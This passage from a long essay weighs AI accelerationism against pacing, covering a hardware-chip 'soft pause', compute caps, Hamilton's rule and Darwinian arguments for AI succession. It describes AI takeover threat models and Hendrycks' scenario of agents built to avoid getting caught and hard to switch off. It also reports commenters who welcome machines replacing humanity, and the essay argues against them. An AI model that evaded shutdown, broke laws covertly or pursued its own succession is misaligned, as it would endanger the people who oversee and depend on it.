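By 2025, Buterin thought superintelligence might be only a few years away. Air filters and better software might not be ready by then, so the update also discusses how to slow AI down. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article* (2025) summarises his two proposals.

He would first make those who use, deploy and develop AI legally liable for harm, to give them a financial reason to prevent it. If that was not enough, he would want governments to be able to order a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical period, to give people time to prepare.

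Buterin suggested building the pause into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. Each machine would contain a chip that let it keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same approval would work for every machine, so any one body could stop them all by refusing to sign, but the bodies could not shut down one company's computers while letting another's run.

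After a cut of 90 per cent, researchers could still run smaller experiments and study the systems they already had. This would help safety research more than a complete shutdown would, but people could also find more efficient ways to train a dangerous model.

### An accelerationist case for pacing

Buterin would accept some loss of progress to slow AI, but Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, argues that slowing the most capable systems helps progress. The subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a soldiers' saying. Rao first posted the essay on September 13, the day after Amodei called for pacing.

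Steady progress is faster over time if hurrying causes interruptions that take more time than it saves. Suppose one developer advances 10 units a month but loses three months of every year to accidents and their consequences, while another advances 8 units a month without a break. After a year the first has advanced 90 units and the second 96. At these speeds, hurrying is worthwhile only if accidents and their consequences take less than 2.4 months a year.

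Gene therapy suffered such a setback in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators suspended the university's gene therapy trials. Money and researchers left the field, which took roughly a decade to recover. AI companies have interrupted some of their own work after incidents this year, but a rival that avoids accidents by luck could still come out ahead.

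Pacing need not mean less AI for the public. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause because pacing also allows people to speed up when security is good enough. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan accept that slowing down could delay cures and other benefits. But they think that with the right preparation, AI might advance faster and spread more widely than it does today while people still manage the risks of self-improving AI.

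Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how this could work within one company. In their example, the company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research into more capable AI and 19 per cent to serve customers. They would cut the research share to 19 per cent, raise the customer share to 51 per cent, and give more to safety work and safeguards. Someone who wants AI for today's patients and businesses might well prefer this, but Verdon presumably would not, because he wants intelligence itself to grow as fast as possible.

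Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. Bostrom feared a jump in progress at the end of a ban. The end of a cap could also cause one, since a company that went from 19 per cent back to 64 would more than triple its research computing at once.

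The case for limiting how fast a technology spreads is stronger if its harms become harder to repair as it spreads. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who does not know whether a technology is dangerous. Slow expansion gives the regulator time to find out and others time to develop remedies. The best limits in the model are adaptive, allowing faster expansion after good news.

But slowing down can also raise the risk. A developer who runs a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each month for a year has a total risk of about 22 per cent. If he cuts the monthly risk to 1 per cent but takes three years, the total is about 30 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a model of pacing rules. When safety research was only a quarter as productive as in the model's main estimate, a ceiling on risk raised the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage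 points, though such comparisons depend on how the model scales its hazards. As in Bostrom's timing models, extra time helps only if people use it to make the technology safer.

Rao's argument also gives accelerationists a reason to slow down only as long as doing so leads to faster progress. If a reckless developer turned out to be faster in the long run, a consistent accelerationist who didn't also care about the danger would have to support that developer.

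### Technologies that serve attack and defence

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back bad technologies while keeping the good ones. In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he wrote that the parts of technology and their underlying sciences were so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would stop the bad ones. He pointed to attempts to separate secret military science from open science, which he thought had never succeeded for longer than "perhaps half a decade".

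AI itself is an obvious example. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to fix can find the same flaws for a thief. Suppose, in the earlier example, that speeding up protective work by some percentage speeds up the dangerous work by half as much. If protective work speeds up by 20 per cent, the protection still arrives about five and a half months after the danger. Closing that gap takes an increase of 50 per cent, which brings both technologies in year 4. If five-sixths or more of the increase spills over to the dangerous work, no increase can close the gap.

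So the objection defeats some choices but not the whole approach. Cleaner air gives an attacker almost no help, whereas research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them may help him a great deal. Von Neumann's half a decade is also much longer than the one year the example needs. He was writing about secrecy, which may last longer or shorter than a head start in engineering, but protection only has to arrive slightly before the danger, so the two don't need to be kept apart forever.

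### Who chooses

E/acc supporters object that somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and that this person will have too much power. Buterin shares this worry, and in a passage quoted by Unchained he objects that both camps have too many plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

Speeding up a technology requires much less power than slowing one down. A foundation that pays for air filters has no power to forbid anything, and if it backs the wrong filter, it mostly wastes its own money. Many foundations, companies and governments can make different choices at the same time, so the half of d/acc that speeds technologies up keeps the variety that Verdon values.

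The soft pause needs central power. The approval covers every machine, so the controllers cannot easily use it to favour a friend. A single order to run or stop is also the kind of simple instruction that Verdon thinks a central authority should give. But each of the three bodies could threaten to withhold its signature to get something it wanted. Governments would also have to agree on which bodies to trust and how to stop manufacturers from leaving out the chip.

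The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises two further difficulties for any limit on speed. It cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually end up controlling the rules that govern them, so the leading AI companies might shape a limit to suit themselves. The second difficulty is that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check these disclosures. That would partly solve the measurement problem, but someone would still have to choose the auditor and keep the companies from capturing it.

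### Defence against a superintelligence

*My techno-optimism* cites the way people have dealt with earlier problems as a reason for hope. One generation of technology caused smog and damaged the ozone layer, and later technology, together with deliberate political effort, reduced the harm. But people had years to notice that damage and respond, while a superintelligence that turned against humanity might leave them no time to build technology to fix the problem.

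A defender also has to protect every route, because an attacker needs only one that is open. If there are ten independent routes and each defence has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent. A superintelligence might also find a route that nobody had thought of.

Defence is still useful against weaker systems and people who misuse them, and it might slow a takeover or make it more difficult. But vaccines and secure software do not align a superintelligence's goals with human goals. Buterin hopes that people will eventually merge with AI closely enough to keep some control, but Alexander doubts that a human partner would continue to add anything.

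Until then, his answer depends on slowing AI down, and a year or two may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

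## The objection that competition gives humans no reason to help a rival

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a well-known novelist, wrote it under the name Cellarius. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than plants and animals had. As an example, he wrote that small watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people were giving machines more power every day, along with self-regulating devices that would one day do for them what intellect had done for humans. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote, and humans would in time become the inferior race.

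Butler's argument up to this point closely resembles Nick Land's, but Butler concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and that anyone who wished the human species well should destroy every machine.

Butler was at least half joking. Two years later he took the opposite side in the same newspaper, and in 1872 he turned the idea into part of a novel, *Erewhon*, about a country that had long ago destroyed most of its machines. Still, the letter raises a difficulty for the argument from competition. Butler and Land both think machines are evolving rivals that are likely to win, but Butler advises people to fight them and Land advises people to get out of the way. The shared premise doesn't settle which of them is right, so each must be relying on something else.

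The objection is that competition itself gives a competitor no reason to help a rival that may destroy it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what accelerationists mean when they say that competition should decide.

### Whatever wins is right

An accelerationist might mean that winning makes an outcome right. By that standard, it would be right for AI to displace humanity, but equally right for humans to win. Humans compete with whatever they have, including laws, treaties, inspectors and bans. If a treaty stopped advanced AI for a century, the people who wrote it would have won, and that outcome would be right by the same standard.

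People also can't use this principle to decide which side to help before the outcome is known. Believing that the better team always wins gives a football fan no reason to support either team, and it certainly gives the players no reason to help their opponents score.

Accelerationists could reply that laws don't count, and that only the winner of an unrestrained competition is right. But restraint is common in nature. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers lay, which leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen. The human immune system destroys some cells that have begun to multiply out of control, although those cells are outcompeting their neighbours, and few people would say it should spare them because they are fitter.

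Someone who wants to exclude laws from the competition therefore has to explain why. The usual explanation is Hayek's, that free markets achieve better results than planners do. That may be true, but it justifies competition by its results, so people can ask whether human extinction would be a good result.

### Everyone should pursue their own survival

A more Darwinian interpretation is that every competitor should look after itself. So if AI is a competitor, humans should resist it, or at least not help it.

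Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" is advice for a competition among humans in which AI is a tool. It seems to avoid this conclusion because he thinks people who build AI will do better than people who don't. But if AI is also a competitor, the engineers who build it gain an advantage over other people while everyone, including them, loses ground to AI.

It may still be in her interest to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates this kind of trap with pairs of animals, but its numbers could equally describe two AI developers. If both hold back, each gets 11. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 20 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 5. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 11.

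So self-interest gives each developer a reason to race, but also gives both a reason to want an enforceable rule against racing. An accelerationist who appeals to self-interest has to accept both reasons.

A builder who wants AI to replace humanity might say he is pursuing his own goals, just as everyone else should. He does nothing wrong under this principle, but it gives the rest of humanity an equally good reason to stop him.

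### Competition produces something valuable

Other accelerationists value competition for what it creates. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), an essay about the dispute over AI risk, a follower of Land who writes as lumpenspace said that "more intelligence" is good "up to the point where there is only intelligence". He also thinks this is the natural fate of the universe.

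Lumpenspace's view depends on intelligence being valuable, and Darwin's theory doesn't make it any more valuable. Suppose a virus killed all humans, and all the machines stopped soon afterwards because nobody was left to maintain them. The virus would have won the competition, so someone who valued victory would have to be satisfied. Anyone who valued intelligence would have wanted laboratories and governments to stop the virus. That presumably includes Lumpenspace, who supports natural selection because he expects it to produce intelligence.

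Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, doubted that competition would favour intelligence. Chance spreads many traits that are neither useful nor harmful, and intelligence takes energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. If the benefits of a larger brain do not outweigh the energy it uses, selection works against it. Lumpenspace answered that more intelligent creatures win when all their other traits are equal. Quetzal_rainbow replied that they never are. Bacteria seem to support this reply, since they have thrived without brains for more than three billion years.

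A person who wants more intelligence, or more conscious minds, therefore has reason to choose the method that produces them most reliably. Sometimes that will be open competition. But people turned wolves into sheepdogs by choosing which animals to breed, which worked much faster than leaving the wolves to compete.

### Joining the winning side

Someone could also support AI out of prudence. If machines are going to win, it may be wise to be on good terms with them.

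Collaborating works only if the winner rewards the people who helped it or punishes those who did not. Otherwise collaborators are treated like everyone else. One of Grace's readers suggested that a machine free of restrictions would recognise who had opposed its acceleration, and that people might as well be kind to it and hope for kindness in return.

Human conquerors sometimes reward collaborators, partly because they may need more of them in the next war. A machine that had already won might not need anyone. Land's own theory makes gratitude even less likely, because a machine that used any resources to return old favours would lose to one that used everything to become more intelligent. Its engineers might train it to be grateful, but if they could do that reliably, they could also train it not to destroy humanity.

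Roko's basilisk is the version of the argument that relies on a threat. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Fear of this punishment would then make people help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. This is a weak reason to build AI. Once the machine exists, punishing people takes effort and can't change whether they helped, so the machine would need another reason to carry out the threat. It also gains nothing by threatening people who ignore the threat. And a different superintelligence might punish the people who did help, for instance because they had been reckless with everyone's lives. Without a reason to expect one of these machines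 more than the other, people can't tell whether helping would make them more or less likely to be punished.

### Hamilton's rule

Animals do sometimes help others at their own expense, and biologists have a good explanation of when natural selection favours this. William Hamilton published it in 1964. In its simplest form, selection favours helping if

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and B is the number the recipient can expect to gain. The relatedness r is the probability that the two carry copies of the same gene from a shared ancestor. The table shows what the rule implies when C is one.

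| Recipient | r | rB if B = 3 | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling, or child | 1/2 | 1.5 | More than 2 |
| Grandchild | 1/4 | 0.75 | More than 4 |
| Full cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | More than 8 |
| Unrelated machine | 0 | 0 | No benefit is enough |

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when the relative's benefit, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. A benefit three times the loss is enough to favour helping a sibling but not a cousin. An AI shares no genes with humans, so its relatedness is zero and the rule doesn't favour helping it, however much it gains.

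According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a more general form of Hamilton's rule covers all natural selection, including cases where r is zero. But when r is zero, rB − C can be positive only if C is negative, which means the act benefits the helper. People may well build AI because they profit from it, but then they aren't making a sacrifice for the AI's sake, and building it stops making sense if the AI later destroys them.

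Successionists such as Moravec and Sutton compare AIs to children. A biological child has a relatedness (r) of one half to each parent, and parents usually survive having a child. Even then, Hamilton's rule would favour a parent giving up all further offspring only if the child gained more than twice as many offspring as the parent gave up.

A successionist could say that AIs inherit human ideas instead of human genes, because they learn from human writing. One could work out a version of Hamilton's rule for ideas. It would help explain which ideas spread, but an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it, as a chain letter does by frightening its readers into copying it.

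None of this makes it irrational to love a machine. Parents who adopt an unrelated baby are not making a mistake about biology, because they care about the baby and not about spreading their genes. A successionist may care about AIs in a similar way. But calling AIs our children then expresses a judgement about their value. He can't derive that judgement from evolutionary theory, so he has to defend it on other grounds to people who don't share it.

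The feeling of kinship is also easy to trigger by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many animals identify relatives by simple clues such as who lives nearby. Birds feed whatever chick is in their nest, which is how cuckoos get other birds to raise cuckoo chicks. An AI that talks like a person may bring out protective feelings for a similarly poor reason.

### From "is" to "ought"

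Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour spreads, but neither it nor any other part of evolutionary theory establishes what anyone should do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume observed that writers on morality kept moving from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap. "AI will outcompete humans" is a claim about what will happen. To conclude that humans ought to let it, an accelerationist also needs a premise about what is good or right.

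Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", is the most famous example of someone who left out this step. As *Jungle versus Garden* summarises his view, no government interferes with competition among other living things, so none should interfere with it among people.

Even the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most combative public defender, rejected this. In an 1888 essay he compared nature to a gladiators' show in which the strongest, quickest and most cunning animals live to fight again. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (2015), he went on to contrast the "non-ethical man", who fights to the end, with the ethical man, who puts his energy into "setting limits to the struggle".

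Huxley developed the argument in "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He agreed that evolution had probably produced people's moral feelings, but said it had produced their immoral ones too. A thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does, so the origin of their feelings can't show which of them is better. He also thought the word "fittest" misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

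Huxley concluded that society makes moral progress by combating natural selection, not by imitating it. Critics thought he had drawn the contrast too sharply. The Spectator replied that year that evolution had produced moral laws just as it had produced the falcon's beak. The American philosopher John Dewey, in his own *Evolution and Ethics*, argued that some of Huxley's statements in the lecture did not fit such a complete opposition between moral progress and natural selection.

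The critics were probably right that conscience and law are part of nature too. This does not help accelerationists, because if evolution produced human law, a law against building dangerous AI is as natural as the AI.

G. E. Moore made the philosophical point most carefully in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He wrote that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive. Spencer had argued at length that some kinds of conduct were more evolved than others, and then wrote as though he had shown that the more evolved kinds were better. Moore also noted that Europeans had applied the theory to themselves, taking their survival at the expense of Native Americans as a sign that they were the higher race, when the facts showed only that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us".

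Moore acknowledged that Spencer elsewhere made the goodness of more evolved conduct depend on whether life brings more pleasure than pain. In that case pleasure is what matters, and evolution is at most a guide to where people will find it. Similarly, an accelerationist who values competition because it produces intelligence has to show that competition is a reliable guide to intelligence.

Moore also accepted that someone could believe, without any fallacy, that evolution has been progress on the whole. Accelerationists often argue from this kind of record, expecting competition's next product to be good because it has already produced eyes, brains and cheap computers. But Moore argued that calling the record progress is already a moral judgement. Even if that judgement is correct, it does not follow that everything new is better than what came before. People would have to judge the next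 step itself, which in this case might be the end of humanity.

Moore called the attempt to define goodness in natural terms the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he found it in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham as well as in evolutionary ethics. Many philosophers now disagree and think goodness might be a natural property, such as whatever makes creatures flourish. The competition objection doesn't depend on who is right, because a philosopher who identifies goodness with flourishing still has no reason to identify it with defeating rivals.

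The is–ought gap is a problem for Butler as well. Humans evolved to want to survive, but that does not mean they ought to. Butler addressed his letter, though, to people who already wish their species well, which includes nearly everyone. A person who wants herself and her children to live has a reason not to help something that may kill them, and she does not have to prove that humans ought to survive. A commenter called dirk made this point by asking lumpenspace why one should "learn to love the thresher" if natural selection is going to destroy everything one loves.

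### Whose side to be on

Scott Alexander tests this objection with an imaginary invasion in *Should The Future Be Human?* Scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth and learn from translated messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are far more advanced, but a trick such as a microbe or a computer virus might still defeat them. Alexander asks whether people should use it. He bets that even Larry Page, who called Musk a speciesist, would support the humans.

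Alexander doubts that this would be speciesism. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He bases his answer on the basic rights that the aliens would violate, however advanced they are.

AI differs from the fleet because humans are building it. If anything, that makes the argument from competition look weaker. Suppose the aliens were stranded near Mars and asked Earth to send them fuel. Hardly anyone would think their superior technology was a reason to send it.

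The example assumes that the aliens intend to kill everybody, whereas nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. If there were a 90 per cent chance that the aliens were bringing cures for every disease and a 10 per cent chance that they were coming to kill everybody, some people might want to send the fuel. But they would do it for the cures, not because the aliens were fitter.

Bernard Williams considered a harder case in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and very well-informed aliens who study humanity carefully and conclude that things would go better without it. A person who judged everything from an impartial point of view might have to agree with them and help. Williams thought the only question left at that point was "Which side are you on?"

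Williams denied that there is any cosmic ranking of importance, so he did not claim that humans are at the top of one. People care about other humans in particular because they are human themselves, and he thought this loyalty was a respectable part of ethics that needed no deeper foundation.

Alexander objects to killing and theft, so he could accept a successor that replaced humanity peacefully, while Williams's appeal to loyalty gives people a reason to refuse even a peaceful replacement. That appeal is also riskier, because people have used loyalty to their own group to excuse terrible treatment of others. An accelerationist who wants humans to help their rivals has to overcome both arguments, and pointing out that the rivals will win doesn't answer either.

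### Earlier species would have blocked us

Lumpenspace replied to such worries that he was very happy the australopithecines, small-brained apes that walked upright in Africa some two to four million years ago, had not won their own battle against Darwinism. Another commenter mentioned trilobites, which would surely have disliked a future with humans but without them. If every species had been able to protect itself against what came next, humans would not exist.

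Humans benefited when earlier species gave way, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no species should ever give way to another. But this does not mean that those earlier species had a reason to help us. Many people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together. They can be glad to be alive without thinking that the soldiers should have wanted the war to start.

The examples are also poor matches for AI. One australopithecine species was probably our ancestor, so its own descendants succeeded it. Trilobites were not our ancestors, and they died out about 250 million years before humans existed, so the two never competed.

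A commenter called Knight Lee reversed the comparison, arguing that if our chimpanzee-like ancestors had known humans were coming and could have influenced what we were like, they would have wanted us to have more sympathy for chimpanzees and not to use them for laboratory experiments and entertainment. Lumpenspace answered that creatures designed by apes would be even more violent than we are. That may be true, and it is a reason to think carefully about which values to give an AI. But the apes would still have done better with successors who cared about them, so it isn't a reason for them to leave the matter to chance.

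### Cooperation also evolves

Natural selection produces partnerships as well as fights, and Verdon expects humans and machines to become partners. A commenter on Grace's essay, hold_my_fish, argued that both sides would gain enormously from working together on new technology, so an intelligent machine would regard conflict as a stupid waste, at least until somebody had built a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's energy). Another commenter, xpym, replied that exterminating humans might look stupid only to humans.

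A standard result in the theory of cooperation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a machine can treat humans fairly at a cost of c in each round of dealings and gets a benefit of b from their cooperation in return. If it cheats, they stop cooperating with it for good. With a probability w of another round each time, fairness pays if

w × b > c

If b is 3 and c is 1, fairness is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is more than one in three. If machines learn to do most of what humans do, and b falls to 1.1, that chance has to be above 91 per cent. Once b is below 1, fairness is not worthwhile even if the two sides deal with each other forever.

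In his 1863 letter, Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and that machines would treat people well because they needed them for building, feeding and repairs. He made this conditional on machines not yet being able to reproduce by themselves. The comparison with horses became less reassuring when tractors and lorries took over their work on American farms, where the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

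Some partnerships last much longer. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into larger cells more than a billion years ago. Neither the mitochondria nor the cells can now live without the other. But human mitochondria have only 37 genes left, and the cell's nucleus controls most of what they do. If humans ended up in that position, they might be numerous and their survival secure, but it would still be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

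Accelerationists are right that Darwin's theory allows cooperation between humans and AI, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. People who want a lasting partnership have to find ways to keep cooperation useful for the machines' goals, or build machines that have cooperation itself as a goal.

### Helping pays while AI is useful

For now, AI does what people ask and they gain a great deal from it, so helping it seems to be good for them. A broader version of Hamilton's rule takes account of this. Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, replace relatedness with the stake s that one individual has in another's success, whether through shared genes or a shared fate. Helping then pays if

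sB > C

Helping an unrelated machine can therefore be worthwhile. If people have a stake of 0.5 in an AI's success, helping it gain 3 while losing 1 themselves is as worthwhile as giving the same help to a sibling.

But a stake can be negative, and unlike relatedness it can change over time. Stewart and colleagues give the example of two footballers who play for the same club but different countries. Each wants the other to do well when they play for the club and badly when their countries meet. If one helps the other train, the other will still be a better player when they are opponents. Likewise, an AI that humans have made more capable stays more capable if it later competes with them for electricity or land.

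Negative stakes also explain why people may go on building a rival. Suppose a builder earns 2 by giving an AI a benefit of 3, and everyone's stake in the AI is −0.5, meaning each person loses half of what the AI gains. The builder loses 1.5 this way but still has a net gain of 0.5, so she has a reason to build. Her neighbours each lose 1.5 and earn nothing, so they have a reason to stop her.

Stewart and colleagues stress that people often misjudge their stakes in one another because the effects are delayed and hard to trace. They are mainly concerned with people who mistake potential partners for enemies. Someone who treats every AI as an enemy may be making that mistake and could lose benefits. Assuming that today's useful assistant will always be on our side may be the opposite mistake.

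This is the most convincing of the replies, because people do have reasons to build useful machines. But those reasons last only as long as humans benefit, so they support building AI that stays useful and stopping before it becomes a rival.

### If resistance is futile

Accelerationists sometimes say that nobody can stop AI anyway. Butler also anticipated this argument in his letter, writing that if people could no longer destroy the machines, that would prove that "the mischief is already done" and that humans were slaves who had accepted their position.

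Whether resistance is futile is a question of fact. If it is, people have a good reason not to waste their lives on it, and some might reasonably stand aside. But they would still have no reason to help. Building AI takes years of work and a great deal of money, and if the machines are certain to win without human help, that effort is unnecessary.

### Accelerationists who argue from human benefit

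The competition objection does not apply to people who want AI because they expect it to be good for humans. Andreessen expects it to save lives, and Bostrom has calculated that people now alive may live longer if they accept a large risk from AI. Both give humans a reason to build AI that does not depend on whether it is fitter than they are. If they are wrong, it is because they have misjudged the risk or the benefits, or because nobody may impose such a risk on other people.

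The objection also doesn't apply to people who think AI will never be a rival. Butler's second article, *Lucubratio Ebria*, published in The Press in 1865, is an early statement of this view. He now wrote that machines were extra limbs, and that it was a mistake to treat them as living things and expect them to triumph over mankind. He described an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry, and a railway train as a giant foot that five hundred people could own at once.

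If machines are limbs, the competition is between people with more of them and people with fewer. Butler noticed this too, and joked that the wealthy Rothschilds were the most astonishing organisms the world had seen because they could set so much machinery in motion. He added that a man with the power of a thousand horses was more highly organised than a man with the power of one, but not a better man.

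Supporters of an American victory over China reason in a similar way. As long as AI obeys its owners, a country that builds it strengthens itself, not its rival. But if the AI might escape control, both countries could lose. Grace compares winning this kind of contest to a dog getting away from its owner and running into the road. The dog gets to go where it wants, but it may be hit by a car.

Grace thinks that accelerationists and their opponents mostly want the same things, since everyone would rather have a good future than die, and that they disagree about the facts. Matthew Barnett, who counts himself on the accelerationist side, replied that they also disagree about values, including how bad it would be if delaying AI let their ageing parents die of something it could have cured. Another commenter observed that some people would happily accept a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50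 per cent chance of a superintelligence that served humanity, while others would refuse a 10 per cent risk of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of utopia.

The people on both sides of these disagreements think that what happens to humans matters. An accelerationist of this kind has to change his mind if the evidence shows that faster AI would be worse for humans, while someone who sides with whoever wins the competition does not.

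## Whether natural selection governs AI development

The argument from competition assumes that natural selection is already at work on AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the same assumption in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), one of the best-known warnings against AI. He predicts that competition will produce selfish machines, so he wants people to restrain competition.

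Others reject the assumption that natural selection governs AI development. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun as saying that AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection" and so did not need to evolve a survival instinct. If he is right, accelerationists can't use natural selection to support their position, and Hendrycks needs a different argument for his fears about AI.

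### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differing rates of copying. The usual statement of these three conditions comes from a 1970 paper by the biologist Richard Lewontin. None of them requires DNA, so software could meet them too.

AI models vary. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, held more than two million by late 2025, and users had adapted many of them for particular jobs. Companies vary in what they build and how carefully they test it. Agents, which are models with tools for taking actions, can vary even when they run on the same model, because their instructions and memories differ.

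It is less clear where new variation would come from if people stopped supplying it. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) claims that modern AI systems do not naturally contain heritable variation, because a single model doesn't generate variants of itself. Copying errors are unlikely to supply it. Cells make roughly one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, which is enough variation for evolution, but a computer can check a copied file and correct it. Most variation in AI therefore comes from deliberate changes, such as an engineer altering the training data or an agent rewriting its own instructions.

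Developers reuse code, training data and sometimes the trained model itself when they build new models, and Hendrycks argues that any resulting resemblance is enough to meet natural selection's requirement of inheritance. Agents can also pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes this as Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that giraffes inherited the necks their parents had stretched. Companies meet the requirement less well. Former OpenAI employees took their knowledge with them when they founded Anthropic, but companies mostly grow, shrink and imitate each other without having anything like offspring.

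Inheritance could become weaker if AIs design their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that such a successor might have little in common with its parent. In his model, people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive, but the AIs determine what those descendants are like. Unlike in Fisher's theorem, average fitness need not rise. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level the AIs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

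Models also spread at different rates. A popular model may run on many thousands of machines at once, while developers switch off unpopular ones. So models and agents meet all three conditions at least loosely.

Meeting the conditions for natural selection doesn't by itself make AIs dangerous, since Hendrycks says musical genres and car designs meet them too. He argues that advanced AI agents differ from car designs because they might act for themselves and do without people. The argument then depends on which traits help an agent spread.

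### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AIs

Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions need no malice or plan to do this, and a gene that made them spare the cubs would soon become rare.

Hendrycks thinks that business competition will have a similar effect on AI. Companies give work to AIs because AIs cost less than employees. Once an AI has gone months without a mistake, a company stops checking its work, and competitors who go on checking have higher costs. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent that a business can't easily switch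 off will also tend to last longer than one that it can.

Armies face the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they don't. They may well take the risk. He concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build safe AIs, because others will build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete the safe ones.

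The argument assumes that bad behaviour is profitable. If an agent that breaks the law earns a company an extra $20 million a year and carries a 5 per cent chance of a $300 million fine, the expected fine is $15 million and the company still gains $5 million a year on average. If the chance of a fine rises to 10 per cent, the company loses $10 million a year on average, and selection favours an honest agent. Which agent selection favours therefore depends heavily on the courts and the police.

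Hendrycks reaches the opposite practical conclusion to the accelerationists. He wants more safety research, no legal rights for AIs for the next several decades, and cooperation between companies and countries "to extinguish competitive pressures". He also disagrees with Page and Sutton about what competition would do for the AIs. Evolution often produces arms races that leave no species better off, and he thinks it could leave AIs in perpetual conflict with each other.

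### AI as a domestic animal

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish machines. They compare AI with domestic animals. Dogs also meet the conditions, because they vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have often killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, which has made many breeds obedient.

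An experiment on foxes in Siberia shows how quickly selective breeding can work. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred silver foxes only for tameness, choosing about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups sought out human company and licked people as dogs do, and by the twentieth, 35 per cent did.

Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies, including selective breeding. The selfishness that Hendrycks fears is typical of blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argues that people who compete choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices hardly differ from natural selection.

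Modern chickens are some evidence for his view. Farmers competing on price have bred birds that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s. In a 2008 British study, more than a quarter of the birds walked badly by 40 days old, though no farmer wanted lame chickens. But this harmed the chickens rather than the farmers, who would have had a much stronger reason to change course if the birds had become dangerous to them.

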